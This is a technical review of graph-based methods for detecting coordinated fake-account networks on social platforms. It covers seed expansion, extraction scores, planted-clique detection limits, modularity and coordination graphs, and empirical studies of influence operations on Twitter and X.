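The sweep is based on the assumption that the group worth finding has the lowest conductance. Avrachenkov, Kadavankandy and Litvak (2018) show in *Mean Field Analysis of Personalized PageRank with Implications for Local Graph Clustering* that this can be wrong even in a very simple graph. They hid a group of 2,000 accounts among 10,000, with ties twice as likely between two members as between any other pair. The sweep returned 4,686 accounts.

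The sweep correctly returned the larger set, which has lower conductance than the hidden group. Based on expected tie counts, conductance is 0.67 for the hidden group and about 0.49 for a set of 4,686 accounts that contains it. In a random graph with no groups, conductance is lowest for a set of half the accounts, because a bigger set has a larger share of its ties inside. A small or loose group barely changes this, so the set with the lowest conductance is still nearly half the graph.

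Among sets of its own size, the hidden group has the lowest conductance, provided that it is neither too large nor too dense. Avrachenkov and colleagues conclude that the size of a group, if known, can be a better guide than conductance. Green and colleagues note that users typically try a range of settings and keep the result with the lowest conductance, which could lead them to choose a set that is far too large.

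An investigator rarely knows how many accounts an operator runs, but a rough guess can still help. *Neighborhoods are good communities* (Gleich and Seshadhri, 2011) sets ε to 1 divided by ten times the user's desired cluster size, which keeps the pushes, and therefore the sweep, within a limited area. Chen and colleagues skip the sweep and return as many top-ranked accounts as the user asks for. This suits investigators, who can read down the list until the accounts stop looking suspicious.

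Dividing by degree can also make the results worse. In one test on the same kind of graph, with few jumps back to the seed, 7% of the accounts returned were wrong without the division and 72% with it. Members of the hidden group had about 20% more ties than other accounts, so their higher degree helped identify them, and the division removed that clue. New fake accounts might have fewer ties than ordinary users, in which case the division should help.

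### Adding one account at a time

Greedy expansion, a simpler method, starts with the seed and repeatedly adds whichever neighbouring account most improves a score. In *Finding local community structure in networks*, Clauset (2005) uses a score called local modularity. This is the share of ties that stay inside the group, counting only the ties of members who have at least one tie to the outside. Starting from A, the method adds B and then C, raising the score from 0 to 1/3 to 2/3. Adding D lowers it to 1/3, so the peak marks the triangle of A, B and C. The search continues until it reaches a size the user has chosen, and its running time grows with the square of the number of accounts explored.

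Clauset tested the method on simulated networks of 128 nodes in four equal communities. Even when half of each node's 16 ties led to other communities, it classified more than half of the nodes correctly. The method delays adding a high-degree neighbour until it has explored many of that neighbour's contacts, which keeps it from entering other communities too early. This could also make it slow to add a fake account that has gained many ordinary followers.

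Greedy methods can't undo an early mistake unless they include a step for removing accounts. One version with such a step sometimes removes the seed itself, according to *A Survey of Community Search Over Big Graphs* (2019). This could be a useful sign that the suspected account doesn't belong with the others.

A more serious problem is that an operator can exploit the greedy rule of always adding the neighbour that gives the lowest conductance. In *SoK*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues describe such a trap. The operator creates a strip of fake accounts, ties each one to the next two and the previous two, and ties the first two to one ordinary user. If the user's other friends all have at least four ties, a search starting from the user enters the strip and takes in every fake account. It adds the first fake account before those friends because that account has only three ties, and adding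 a neighbour with fewer ties gives a lower conductance.

### Trusted seeds and suspected seeds

To defend against Sybils, which are fake identities that one operator controls in large numbers, Alvisi and colleagues start from an account known to be honest rather than a suspected one. They run the method of Andersen and colleagues from that account and use the ranking as a list of accounts to trust, cut off at whatever length the user needs. They don't treat everyone else as fake, because honest users form many communities with few ties between them, and an honest stranger can look as distant from the starting account as a Sybil.

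When the seed is a suspected account, the ranking becomes a list of accounts to investigate. An honest user who ranks high might then be accused of working for an influence operation, whereas the risk with a trusted seed is that an honest user who ranks low might miss out on some privilege. The suspected seed's real followers are most at risk of a false accusation because they are one step away from it.

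The theory also offers less assurance when the seed is a suspected account rather than a trusted one. Alvisi and colleagues prove that if a trusted community mixes quickly and has few ties to the rest of the graph, a ranking grown from almost any member will give nearly all of the top places to other members. The operator can weaken this guarantee only by persuading people in the community to accept ties. Around a suspected seed, the operator decides which fake accounts have ties to each other, and so controls Conn directly. The operator can also raise Φ by having every account collect ordinary friends, so that the walker soon leaves the network. If the fake accounts have no ties to each other, there is no cluster to grow, and this has been true of some real networks.

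None of these methods was designed for or tested on AI-run accounts. They could still find an AI-run network if its accounts follow and promote each other, which an operator might want to make the accounts look popular.

### Choosing seeds and combining them

Some members of a group make poor seeds, especially those with many ties to the outside. In the two triangles, a walker who starts from C spends 22% of the time in the other triangle, twice as much as one who starts from A. The sweep still finds the right triangle, but it might not in a network whose groups are less clearly separated. This could be a common problem, because the fake account that an investigator notices may well be the one that the most ordinary users follow.

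A very popular seed can produce a large group of mostly unrelated members, as Clauset found in a network of about 410,000 Amazon products that customers often bought together. A Cirque du Soleil album led first to a group of ten albums, all by the same company. A new Harry Potter book, which had 3,117 ties, led to groups of 600 or more items with little in common.

Seeds can also come from the graph. Gleich and Seshadhri treated each account and all its neighbours as a candidate group. In a third of the networks they studied, the best of these groups had conductance as low as the best found by four other methods. Growing clusters from a small number of good neighbourhoods also gave results similar to starting from everywhere in the graph, with far less computation. This would let a platform search without a suspected account, though most of the clusters it found would not be influence networks.

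If the suspected account belongs to an ordinary person, the method gives no warning and returns that person's friends, a group that may well have low conductance and pass a significance test.

Starting from several seeds can make the result more reliable, but it may take many to see the benefit. Avrachenkov and colleagues tested different numbers of seeds on their graph with 2,000 hidden members, each time taking the 2,000 highest-scoring accounts. With 200 seeds, 3.6% of these accounts were outsiders, compared with 44.2% with 20 seeds and 34.5% with two.

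The errors come mostly from the seeds' own neighbours, which receive a large share of the probability whether or not they are members. With 200 seeds, a typical member has ties to about 17 of them and a typical outsider to 8 or 9, so a member usually has more ties to seeds than an outsider does. With 20 seeds, the averages are 1.7 and 0.85, so many outsiders have more ties to seeds than many members do. With two seeds, few members or outsiders have ties to either seed, so fewer outsiders receive a misleadingly large share of the probability.

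Smaller groups are harder still. When the hidden group had only 200 members, 20 seeds produced a list in which 77% of accounts were outsiders. That is much better than random guessing, which would get 98% wrong, but the seeds already made up a tenth of the group. An investigator who knows of only one in fifty of the fake accounts has much less to work with. A real ring might be easier to find, though, if it is much denser than this group, in which ties were only twice as likely as elsewhere.

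Mixing good seeds with bad ones can spoil the result, because an account's score from several seeds is the average of its scores from each seed alone. If the investigator starts from A and E together, the ranking alternates between the two triangles, so neither appears as a set in the sweep, and the best set has a conductance of 2/3. When A and E are run separately, each leads to the correct triangle, with a conductance of 1/7. Alvisi and colleagues similarly warn that when trusted seeds are pooled, a few that happen to be next to fake accounts could give those accounts enough score to reach the top of the combined ranking. An investigator with a dozen uncertain suspects could run each one alone first, then pool only those whose lists overlap.

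## How small and loosely tied can a network be before extraction misses it?

On a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 form a coordinated network, and each member has 50 ties to other members and 50 to outsiders. The network's conductance is 0.5, about the same as that of the hidden community in the 500-node graph, and a tie between two members is about a thousand times as likely as one between a member and an outsider. Even so, neither score from the method of Zhao and colleagues would rank this network first if the platform also had ordinary friendships and communities.

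### Which group comes out first

The table compares the network with three friends who all know each other and with an ordinary community, perhaps the users in one city.

| Group | Accounts | Ties inside, per account | Ties outside, per account | W | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mutual friends | 3 | 2 | 98 | 0.67 | 2 million |
| Coordinated network | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0.05 | 50 million |
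| Ordinary community | 100,000 | 150 | 50 | 0.0014 | 130 million |

With plain W, the trio scores much higher than the network, which could match it only if each member had ties to about two-thirds of the other 999. If every account had 100 ties formed at random, the platform would contain about 167,000 such trios, and real friendships produce far more. Larger sets of mutual friends score even higher (0.9 for ten people), so a search of the whole platform would return a group of close friends.

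The adjusted score solves this problem but creates another. It can be rewritten as

Wₐ(S) = n × (average ties inside S per member) − (sum of the members' degrees),

where n is the number of accounts on the platform. Unless the group is a large share of the platform, the first term dominates, so the adjusted score mostly ranks groups by how many fellow members the average member knows. That is 50 in the network and 150 in the city. The ordinary users don't even need to have more ties in total than the fake accounts. A community of 200,000 people with 80 ties inside and 20 outside would score 60 million.

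The procedure can still find a network that comes second, because it removes each group it finds and searches again. Once the city is removed, the network still scores about 45 million among the remaining 900,000 accounts. But every ordinary community with more internal ties is likely to come out earlier, and a large platform may have thousands of them. Each one needs its own search, and tabu search was already very slow on about 2,000 hospital reports. The network's position in the list would be of little use to an investigator, since it depends on tie counts and not on anything suspicious. If an early group includes some of the fake accounts, removing it also permanently removes their ties to the rest of the network.

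The consistency theorem doesn't settle this case, because it assumes that the group stays a fixed share of a growing graph. It also doesn't give a platform size at which the method starts to work. Its proof relies on expected tie rates, which are a poor guide to very small groups. Three random outsiders have an expected tie rate of about 0.0001, but the search looks for the rare trios in which all three pairs are tied.

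### The planted clique problem

Even if the network had the highest score, a search might not find it. Zhao and colleagues note that maximizing their score is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method in decades. In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the similar example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

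That statement is about the worst case, and a method that fails on some contrived graph may still work on a real one. Theorists therefore study random graphs too. In the planted clique problem, each pair among n accounts is tied with probability 1/2. Someone then picks k accounts at random and adds every missing tie between them, making them a clique, a set in which every account is tied to every other. The task is to find the clique, or just to detect that there is one.

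In principle, searching every possible group of accounts would find even a very small planted clique. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, explain that the largest clique to arise by chance has about 2 log₂ n members, which is about 40 for a million accounts. Anything clearly larger must have been planted. But such a search is impractical, because a million accounts contain about 10¹⁹² groups of 40.

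The known efficient methods, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, need k to be of order √n, or about 1,000 accounts on this platform. Tie counts show why. An ordinary account has about 500,000 ties in this dense graph, with a standard deviation of 500, and a clique member has about k/2 more. With k = 1,000, that is 500 extra ties, or one standard deviation, and about 160,000 ordinary accounts are at least that far above the average by chance. A much smaller clique hardly changes its members' tie counts.

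Counting ties works only when k is somewhat larger, of order √(n log n). Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov (1998), in *Finding a large hidden clique in a random graph*, removed the logarithm by combining information from the whole graph:

1. Write the graph as a table with a 1 for each pair that has a tie and a 0 for every other pair.
2. Compute the table's second eigenvector, which gives each account a number. Clique members tend to have the numbers furthest from zero.
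3. Take the k accounts with the most extreme numbers. At least five-sixths of them are almost certainly clique members.
4. Return every account that has ties to at least three-quarters of these k. Clique members pass easily, while an outsider has ties to only about half of the clique.

This version needs k to be at least 10√n, or 10,000 accounts. To find smaller cliques, Alon and colleagues run it separately on the common neighbours of every small set of accounts. If a set contains only clique members, their common neighbours include the rest of the clique but only a small fraction of the other accounts. The method can therefore find a clique of c√n accounts for any fixed c. To find a clique of 1,000 accounts, though, it would have to try sets of at least seven, and there are about 10³⁸ of those.

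### Whether work in 2026 has moved the limit

Newer algorithms are much better, but they still need a clique of order √n. Kunisky and Mao describe an earlier one that finds a clique of about 607 accounts in a million in little more than the time it takes to read the graph. Their own methods count small patterns of ties. Leaving out constant factors, one of them can find a clique of about 332 accounts in roughly 10¹⁴ steps, and a slower one can find about 76 accounts in 10²⁵ steps. For a platform of fixed size, then, √n is not a hard limit, but the number of steps rises quickly as the group gets smaller.

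Nobody has proved that efficient methods must fail below order √n, but Kunisky and Mao list evidence that they do. Decades of work have produced no efficient method that succeeds there, and several broad families of algorithms provably fail. One of these families, Metropolis search, fails even at order √n, where other methods succeed. It improves a guess through small random changes, so it is related to the tabu search that Zhao and colleagues use. The result doesn't cover tabu search, but it is a reason to suspect that searching one account at a time could miss a group that a better algorithm would find.

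Cryptographers trust the limit enough to base an encryption scheme on it. The scheme in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) is secure if finding small planted cliques is hard and a second conjecture also holds. Several small cliques don't seem to be easier to detect than one. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026) gives lower bounds for two restricted types of algorithm. In these bounds, the total number of planted accounts takes the place of k, the size of a single clique. By that measure, ten rings of 20 accounts would be about as hard to detect as one ring of 200.

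### What changes in a sparse graph

No social platform has ties between half of all pairs of users. *Computational Lower Bounds for Community Detection on Random Graphs* (Hajek, Wu and Xu, 2014) studies a more realistic version, the planted dense subgraph problem, in which the whole graph can be sparse and ties are more likely inside the group than elsewhere by a fixed factor, such as three. The table applies the paper's results to a million accounts, ignoring constant factors.

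| Chance of an ordinary tie | Ties per ordinary account | Smallest group that any method can detect | Smallest group for efficient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 500,000 | of order log n | 1,000 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last column depends on the assumption that planted cliques below order √n are hard to detect. In the bottom row, which is closest to a real platform, more computing power would not help, because a group below the limit leaves too little evidence for any method. If 1,000 accounts were only three times as likely to be tied to each other as to anyone else, the average member would have 0.3 ties inside the group.

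The network in the running example is much easier to find than that, because its inside ties are a thousand times as likely as its outside ones. Hajek, Wu and Xu (2015), in *Recovering a Hidden Community Beyond the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, measure how clearly a group stands out with

λ = K²(p − q)² / ((n − K)q),

where K is the size of the group, p the chance of a tie between two members and q the chance for every other pair. When p is much larger than q, this is close to the square of a member's inside ties divided by an ordinary account's ties. The example gives 50²/50 = 50. Hajek and colleagues prove that belief propagation, in which accounts repeatedly update one another's estimated chance of membership, finds nearly the whole group if λ is above 1/e, or about 0.37. Below that, no method that judges each account only by its surroundings does better than guessing.

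*Finding One Community in a Sparse Graph* (Montanari, 2015) gives the same threshold in terms of degrees. Members need more than √(d/e) extra ties, where d is the degree of an ordinary account. For d = 50 that is 4.3 ties, and the network's accounts have 50 extra.

These theorems are only a rough guide here. Montanari assumes the group is a fixed share of the graph. Hajek and colleagues assume that the group is nearly as large as the graph, that p/q stays bounded, and that the investigator knows K, p and q. But a direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. If ties are random apart from the network, ordinary accounts have about 50 ties and members about 100. Flagging everyone with at least 85 ties would catch about 94% of the network and only about four ordinary accounts. If ordinary accounts also had 100 ties, shared friends would still reveal the network, because two members with a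 tie would have 2.5 friends in common on average, compared with 0.01 for two outsiders.

So ordinary social structure, rather than the √n limit, hides this network. On a real platform, many innocent people have far more than 85 ties, and most friends have friends in common. With a thousand ordinary accounts for every fake one, even a small share of innocent accounts that fit the pattern would outnumber the network.

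A result on cliques suggests that ordinary communities don't always prevent extraction. In *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property*, Guruswami and Wang (2025) let an adversary arrange all the ties among accounts outside the clique, so the rest of the graph can contain communities of any kind. Their efficient algorithm still finds a clique of order √(n log n), which is only slightly larger than the size needed in a random graph. However, the ties between the clique and the other accounts must be random, and the operator of a fake network has a lot of control over those ties.

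### Modularity's resolution limit

Partition methods that maximize modularity can also miss groups below a certain size, even when the groups are clearly defined, as Fortunato and Barthélemy show in *Resolution limit in community detection*. The threshold depends on the number of ties in the whole network, so a method that finds a group on a small platform can miss the same group on a large one.

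Merging two groups raises modularity if they have more ties between them than chance would produce. If their members' degrees add up to K₁ and K₂, and the graph has m ties, the number expected by chance is K₁K₂/(2m). Suppose a platform has 50 million ties and contains two rings of 50 accounts, each account with 100 ties. Each ring's degrees add up to 5,000, so chance would produce 0.25 ties between the rings. A single tie exceeds that, so merging the rings raises modularity, even if every account in each ring is tied to all the others in that ring. For two groups of equal size, the review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) puts the limit below which one tie is enough to favor merging at a total degree of about √(2m) per group. Here that is 10,000, or 100 accounts with 100 ties each.

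The network of 1,000 is ten times larger than this limit, but it could still be merged into a bigger group. By chance, it would have about 20,000 ties to the city of 100,000, or 20 per fake account. If more than 20 of each fake account's 50 outside ties went to people in the city, modularity would be higher with the network inside the city's group. The adjusted extraction score would keep the two apart even if all 50 ties went to the city.

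The adjusted score doesn't fully solve the problem. It is also higher for the two rings of 50 together than for either ring alone, because the one tie between them slightly raises the average number of inside ties. Merging them would do little harm if both were fake, but the same effect could attach a fake ring to an equally tight club of real people. Plain W would never merge two such groups, because the rate of ties inside would drop by almost half.

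Some versions of modularity have a setting that can be adjusted to favor smaller or larger groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, find that this doesn't solve the problem when group sizes vary widely, because a setting fine enough to keep small groups separate breaks up large ones. In some of their test networks, no setting recovered the true groups, although other methods found them easily. An investigator who cares only about the small group may be able to accept large groups being split, but the fragments would add many more groups to check.

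### What extra information can gain

Knowing one member makes the rest of the network much easier to find. In the running example, half of a fake account's 100 neighbours belong to the network, compared with one in a thousand accounts on the platform. Suppose ordinary accounts also have 100 ties and form them at random. An investigator who flags every account with ties to at least two of the known member's neighbours would catch about 72% of the network and only about 30 ordinary accounts. Real friendships would add many more false alarms, especially if the known member's ordinary friends know each other.

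In the planted clique problem, each known member halves the number of outsiders who could still be mistaken for members, because only half of them have a tie to it. With ten known members, fewer than 1,000 out of a million outsiders remain. Avrachenkov and colleagues also point to work on related clustering problems in which the detection threshold disappears once group membership is known for any fixed share of the accounts. For a network of 1,000, that might mean dozens of confirmed accounts, which is more than most investigations start with.

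Narrowing the pool of candidates can help even without a known member. Suppose a filter, such as account creation date, leaves 10,000 candidates, made up of the whole network and 9,000 ordinary accounts from across the platform. Each fake account keeps all 50 of its ties inside the network. Only about 900 of the city's 100,000 members remain, and they average between one and two ties to one another. The network's adjusted score is about 450,000 and the city's is about 12,000, so the network ranks first.

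Filtering works only if it breaks up ordinary communities and leaves the network whole. A filter that drops half of the fake accounts also removes, on average, half of the ties that each remaining fake account has to the others. Filtering by topic is also risky because the people who post about a local election, for example, may well know each other, so their community would keep most of its ties.

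A stricter definition of a tie can also help if it removes most ordinary ties and few of the network's own. Halving the number of ordinary ties doubles λ, but halving the number of inside ties reduces it to a quarter. A definition that cut ordinary ties from 50 to 5 per account and inside ties from 50 to 25 would still raise λ from 50 to 125.

Weighting ties can have a similar effect without discarding any. *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) and *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) both conclude that suitable weights ease the resolution limit, letting modularity pick out much smaller groups. For a fake network, the weights would have to come from something its accounts do together more often than ordinary friends do.

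## Which ties should be searched: friendships or traces of joint action?

The members of a coordinated network have to push the same message, which leaves traces even if they don't follow each other. They may share the same links, post the same text, or repost the same accounts within seconds of each other. A coordination graph connects two accounts when their behaviour is more alike than chance would explain, even if they have never interacted. Most current research on influence operations searches this kind of graph instead of follows and friendships.

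### What follow ties can show

Friend and follower lists are hard to collect, and *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (Weber and Neumann, 2021) points out that a follow soon loses its meaning if the two accounts don't interact. Direct ties are also risky for an operator. If the accounts repost and mention each other, an investigator who finds one can easily find the rest. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) therefore warns that friendships and follows may not be enough to expose a covert operation.

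Some operators create these ties anyway. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) describes fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and spread cryptocurrency scams, among other things. Many of the accounts followed each other, and they often amplified each other's posts. Extraction or seed expansion could have found a dense group in the follow graph, though this is only one network.

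The choice of graph also affects which innocent groups the search finds. Families and sports clubs stand out in a friendship graph but may rarely post the same links. In a coordination graph, the innocent groups are more likely to be fans or activists who have never met.

### Building the graph

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure that many later studies follow:

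1. Choose a trace that independent users would be unlikely to have in common, such as links, images or posting times.
2. Drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
3. Record which accounts used which items.
4. Tie accounts that used the same items, and weight each tie by how similar the two accounts are.
5. Remove the weak ties.
6. Search the remaining graph for groups.

Suppose account A has shared n₁ = 20 different links, account B has shared n₂ = 45, and c = 12 links appear in both lists. A common way to correct for activity is to divide the matches by the square root of the product of the two totals:

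c/√(n₁n₂) = 12/√(20 × 45) = 12/30 = 0.4.

The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Without the division, the busiest accounts would nearly always come first. Two accounts with 500 and 720 links, 360 of them in common, have thirty times as many matches as A and B, but their score is only 0.6.

That is still higher than 0.4, and it shouldn't be. If 1,000 equally popular links are in circulation, two independent accounts will share about n₁n₂/1,000 of them. For the busy pair that is 360, exactly the number they share. For A and B it is 0.9, and the probability of 12 or more matches by chance is less than one in a billion. The division makes busy accounts easier to compare with quiet ones, but it doesn't remove the matches that chance would explain.

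In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) find the same problem in data from a Cuban influence operation. Two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. When hashtags were chosen at random, the typical similarity of two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses each to above 0.9 at 500.

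Popular items should also count for less, because two accounts that both share the day's biggest news story have little in common. Silva and colleagues multiply each account's use of an item by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. With 10,000 accounts, this weight is about 1.1 for a link that half of them shared and 6.9 for a link that ten of them shared. Comparing two accounts multiplies their weights for each item they both used, so a match on the rarer link counts about 40 times as much.

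They then estimate how similar two accounts would be by chance. To do this, they reassign the items at random, keeping each account's activity the same and each item's popularity the same on average. The p-value of a pair is the share of these random trials in which the two accounts are at least as similar as in the real data. Even a strict cut-off of 0.01 leaves many false ties, since about 8,000 of 800,000 independent pairs would fall below it by chance. The random model also does not account for shared interests, so two keen supporters of the same party can still get a very low p-value.

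### Links, texts and timing

Pacheco and colleagues applied their procedure to five kinds of trace on Twitter:

| Trace | Ties kept | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Account names passed from one account to another | All | 7,879 accounts, some of them apparently hijacking names |
| Images about the Hong Kong protests | Top 1% | Three groups with 315 accounts, for and against the protests |
| The same sequence of hashtags on the same day | All | 1,809 accounts over about two months |
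| Reposts about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group | Top 0.5% | Separate groups for and against the organisation |
| Posts in the same 30-minute periods | Top 0.5% | Accounts promoting cryptocurrencies, as well as ordinary spam |

On one day, the largest hashtag group had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated, but people may have signed up for the app openly and sincerely.

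Link sharing was another early trace. In 2020, Giglietto and colleagues proposed a method to find Facebook accounts that share the same links unusually often, which Pacheco and colleagues treat as a special case of their framework. The same idea can work across platforms. Weber and Neumann convert posts from Facebook, Twitter and Tumblr into common actions, such as reposting or using a hashtag, and match accounts on those actions. Their method can tie a Facebook account to a Twitter account that uses the same hashtags, but they don't try to establish whether one person runs both.

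Timing can make any of these traces stronger evidence of joint action, but the results depend heavily on the length of the time window. Weber and Neumann looked for accounts that reposted the same tweets during an Australian regional election. They found 633 accounts with 15-minute windows and 815 with one-day windows, but only 100 accounts were in both sets.

Iannucci and colleagues avoid a fixed window in their 2025 study by letting the weight of a match fade with time. If two accounts use the same item a time Δt apart, and n accounts used that item in all, the match adds

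e^(−βΔt)/(n − 1)

to their tie. A simultaneous match counts as 1/10 if eleven accounts used the item and 1/1,000 if 1,001 did. The constant β sets how fast the weight fades, and the study chooses it separately for each trace by maximizing modularity. This is convenient when no labelled accounts are available, but random graphs can score highly too, so a high score doesn't show that β is right.

### How much work filtering does

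Filtering usually removes most ordinary accounts before the search for groups begins. Silva and colleagues keep an account only if it has at least ten posts with a given kind of item, such as links, and at least ten different items that ten or more accounts used. Their nine datasets combine accounts that Twitter had attributed to influence operations with ordinary accounts that posted on the same topics. Across these datasets, the filters reduced the ordinary accounts from 141,980 to 5,035 and the operation accounts from 9,822 to 4,937, which raised the operations' share of all accounts from about 6% to about half.

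These filters removed half of the operation accounts, and in one Chinese operation only 124 of 699 remained. They would also miss a ring of nine accounts that all share links nobody else uses. The figures for ordinary accounts may be too favourable, because the dataset includes at most 100 posts for each of them, so many may look less active than they were.

Filtering would achieve much less on a whole platform. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an operation, the same survival rates would raise that share to about one in 700. Nearly all the remaining accounts would still be ordinary, and a partition would again have to assign them to groups.

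Removing weak ties is another way to filter. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) starts with 49,333 accounts, measures the similarity of their reposts, hashtags, links, words and images, and keeps only the strongest 0.001% of ties. The researchers then inspect each connected group by hand. Such a strict cutoff probably removes most coincidental ties, but it also removes any network whose accounts are only moderately similar.

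Filtering can also begin with the choice of accounts to compare. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) describe a method, developed for the 2019 British general election, that compares only the most influential accounts. They call the accounts it finds "coordinated" rather than "inauthentic" because they can't tell from the data whether the accounts are genuine.

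### Searching by partition or extraction

*Setting the clock* (2026) describes the usual last step after filtering as community detection with an algorithm such as Louvain, which quickly looks for a partition with high modularity. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) also lists k-cores, sets in which every account has at least k ties to the others. Like extraction, k-cores can leave accounts out. Pacheco and colleagues use connected components, sets of accounts joined by any chain of ties. This works only if nearly every remaining tie is suspicious, because one false tie is enough to merge two groups.

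Partitions can also split an operation across several groups. In 2025, Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods, including several versions of their own, on 26 operations that Twitter had identified. Their main version keeps a separate set of ties for each trace and uses Leiden, another modularity method, to search all the sets together. It had the best average rank on a measure of precision that ignores single accounts and gives more weight to larger groups. But its best-matching group typically contained only a small part of the operation.

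Extraction might do better where a lighter filter leaves many ordinary accounts in the graph, and the score of Zhao and colleagues already works with weighted ties. But the way coordination graphs are built could mislead an extraction method. If 1,000 accounts share one link, every pair of them gets a tie, which makes 499,500 ties, so one popular news story can produce a perfectly dense group. ESSC would flag such a group as highly unusual because it compares the graph with randomly rewired ties. A fairer test would shuffle the links among the accounts, as Silva and colleagues do, and then rebuild the ties.

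No published study appears to have compared either of these extraction methods with a partition on a coordination graph of known fake accounts. Weber and Neumann come fairly close. They first divide the graph with Louvain, then start a group in each part from its heaviest tie. They keep adding the heaviest tie connected to the group until the group's average tie weight drops too far. Accounts that this process doesn't reach remain unassigned. This resembles seed expansion from a pair of accounts, but it ignores boundary ties.

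On the Australian data, this method found 633 accounts in 167 groups. Keeping only the heaviest ties in the whole graph found 85 accounts in 31 groups, and only 36 accounts were in both results. Nobody knew which accounts were coordinated, so the comparison can't show which method was better. Weber and Neumann also tested accounts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. Their method selected 113 of the 1,381 accounts, but the dataset contained no ordinary users, so the test can't measure precision.

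Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä come closest to a direct comparison in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026). They give each pair of accounts a p-value for how close in time the two act on the same items, and convert it to a score of −ln p − 1, which averages zero for independent pairs. Accounts in a coordinated group then have raised scores with one another. One of their methods starts with all accounts and removes them one at a time to find the densest set. Another uses an eigenvector, much like the clique method of Alon and colleagues.

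The √n limit from the previous section also applies here. Assuming independent scores for every pair, the eigenvector method can detect a group of k accounts among n if the average score of pairs within the group is above √n/(k − 1). For 101 accounts among 10,000, the average has to be above 1. A typical pair in such a group would have a p-value of about 0.14, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. The method can therefore detect a group even when the evidence for a single pair is too weak to be useful on its own.

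On the same 26 operations, the eigenvector method did better than all 20 methods from the 2025 study, at least when it used the best trace, reposts of the same post. Its median F1 score for that trace was 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, and is high only if both are. Across all single traces, the method's median F1 was 0.40, which is hardly an improvement.

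The comparison is also not quite fair, because both sides had advantages that a real investigator would lack. The researchers told the eigenvector method how many operation accounts were in each graph, and they scored each earlier method on whichever of its groups best matched the known operation. Knowing the size seems to matter a lot. In the graphs where theory predicted easy detection, a method that removes accounts one at a time had a median F1 of 0.35 without the size, while a related method given the size reached 0.67.

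A dense group was poor evidence of an operation. With the same random model, the method without the size found a set denser than expected by chance in 192 of 199 graphs, but the set contained clearly more operation accounts than a random set of the same size in only 143. With all seven traces combined, the eigenvector method's median precision was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the random model, so most of the accounts it returned were ordinary.

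The average pair had matches in only 1.34 of the seven traces, and different parts of an operation used different ones. This limits the expected benefit of combining traces, which is that a group slightly unusual in seven ways should stand out more than one unusual in a single way.

The choice of random model also mattered. One model spreads each account's actions evenly over the period when the account was active, and it predicted easy detection in 81% of graphs. Another draws the times from everyone who acted on the same item, so that a rush to share breaking news doesn't look suspicious, and it predicted easy detection in only 36%. The first model, which is simpler, also recovered the operations better. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that this is partly an artefact of how the ordinary accounts were sampled, and that operations which hide their timing better may be missing from the data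 because Twitter never caught them.

### Chinese-language accounts on Japanese-language X

Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, show how much a single trace can reveal without a graph. They collected the posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X labelled as Japanese. Many came from accounts that wrote mostly in Chinese. The researchers identified these accounts by the near absence of kana, the phonetic characters used in Japanese but not Chinese. After dropping accounts with fewer than 13 posts, they had 1,065,150 Chinese-language accounts.

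The researchers used repeated text as the trace of joint action. Before comparing posts, they removed emoji, links, mentions and spaces, which operators often vary to make copies look different. The most common text, an offer of a chance to make money, appeared in about 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before this cleaning. The researchers counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts posted it and at least one of them posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts were such texts.

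This rule flagged 734,173 accounts, or 69% of the Chinese-language accounts. The choice of cut-off made little difference, because repeated texts made up either nearly all or almost none of most accounts' posts. Lowering the cut-off from half to 30% would have flagged 72% of the accounts, and raising it to 70% would have flagged 67%.

X's suspensions somewhat support the result. By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.8% of the flagged accounts, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. They don't treat this as proof, since X doesn't publish its reasons and may have suspended accounts for spam without looking for common control. They also applied the rule to one month of Japanese-language accounts and flagged 10.7% of them, compared with 63% of the Chinese-language accounts that month. The study doesn't establish how many of those Japanese-language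 accounts were coordinated.

Other behaviour points to automation. The median time between a flagged account's first and last post was 1.8 days, compared with about ten months for other Chinese-language accounts. Many of the accounts were created in bulk, a median of 8.9 seconds apart. Their posts were mostly offers of money, good wishes, everyday remarks and meaningless fragments, and only 0.038% made political claims. One surge in activity began in November 2024, days after X changed how it pays users for engagement, though the researchers can't show that the change caused it.

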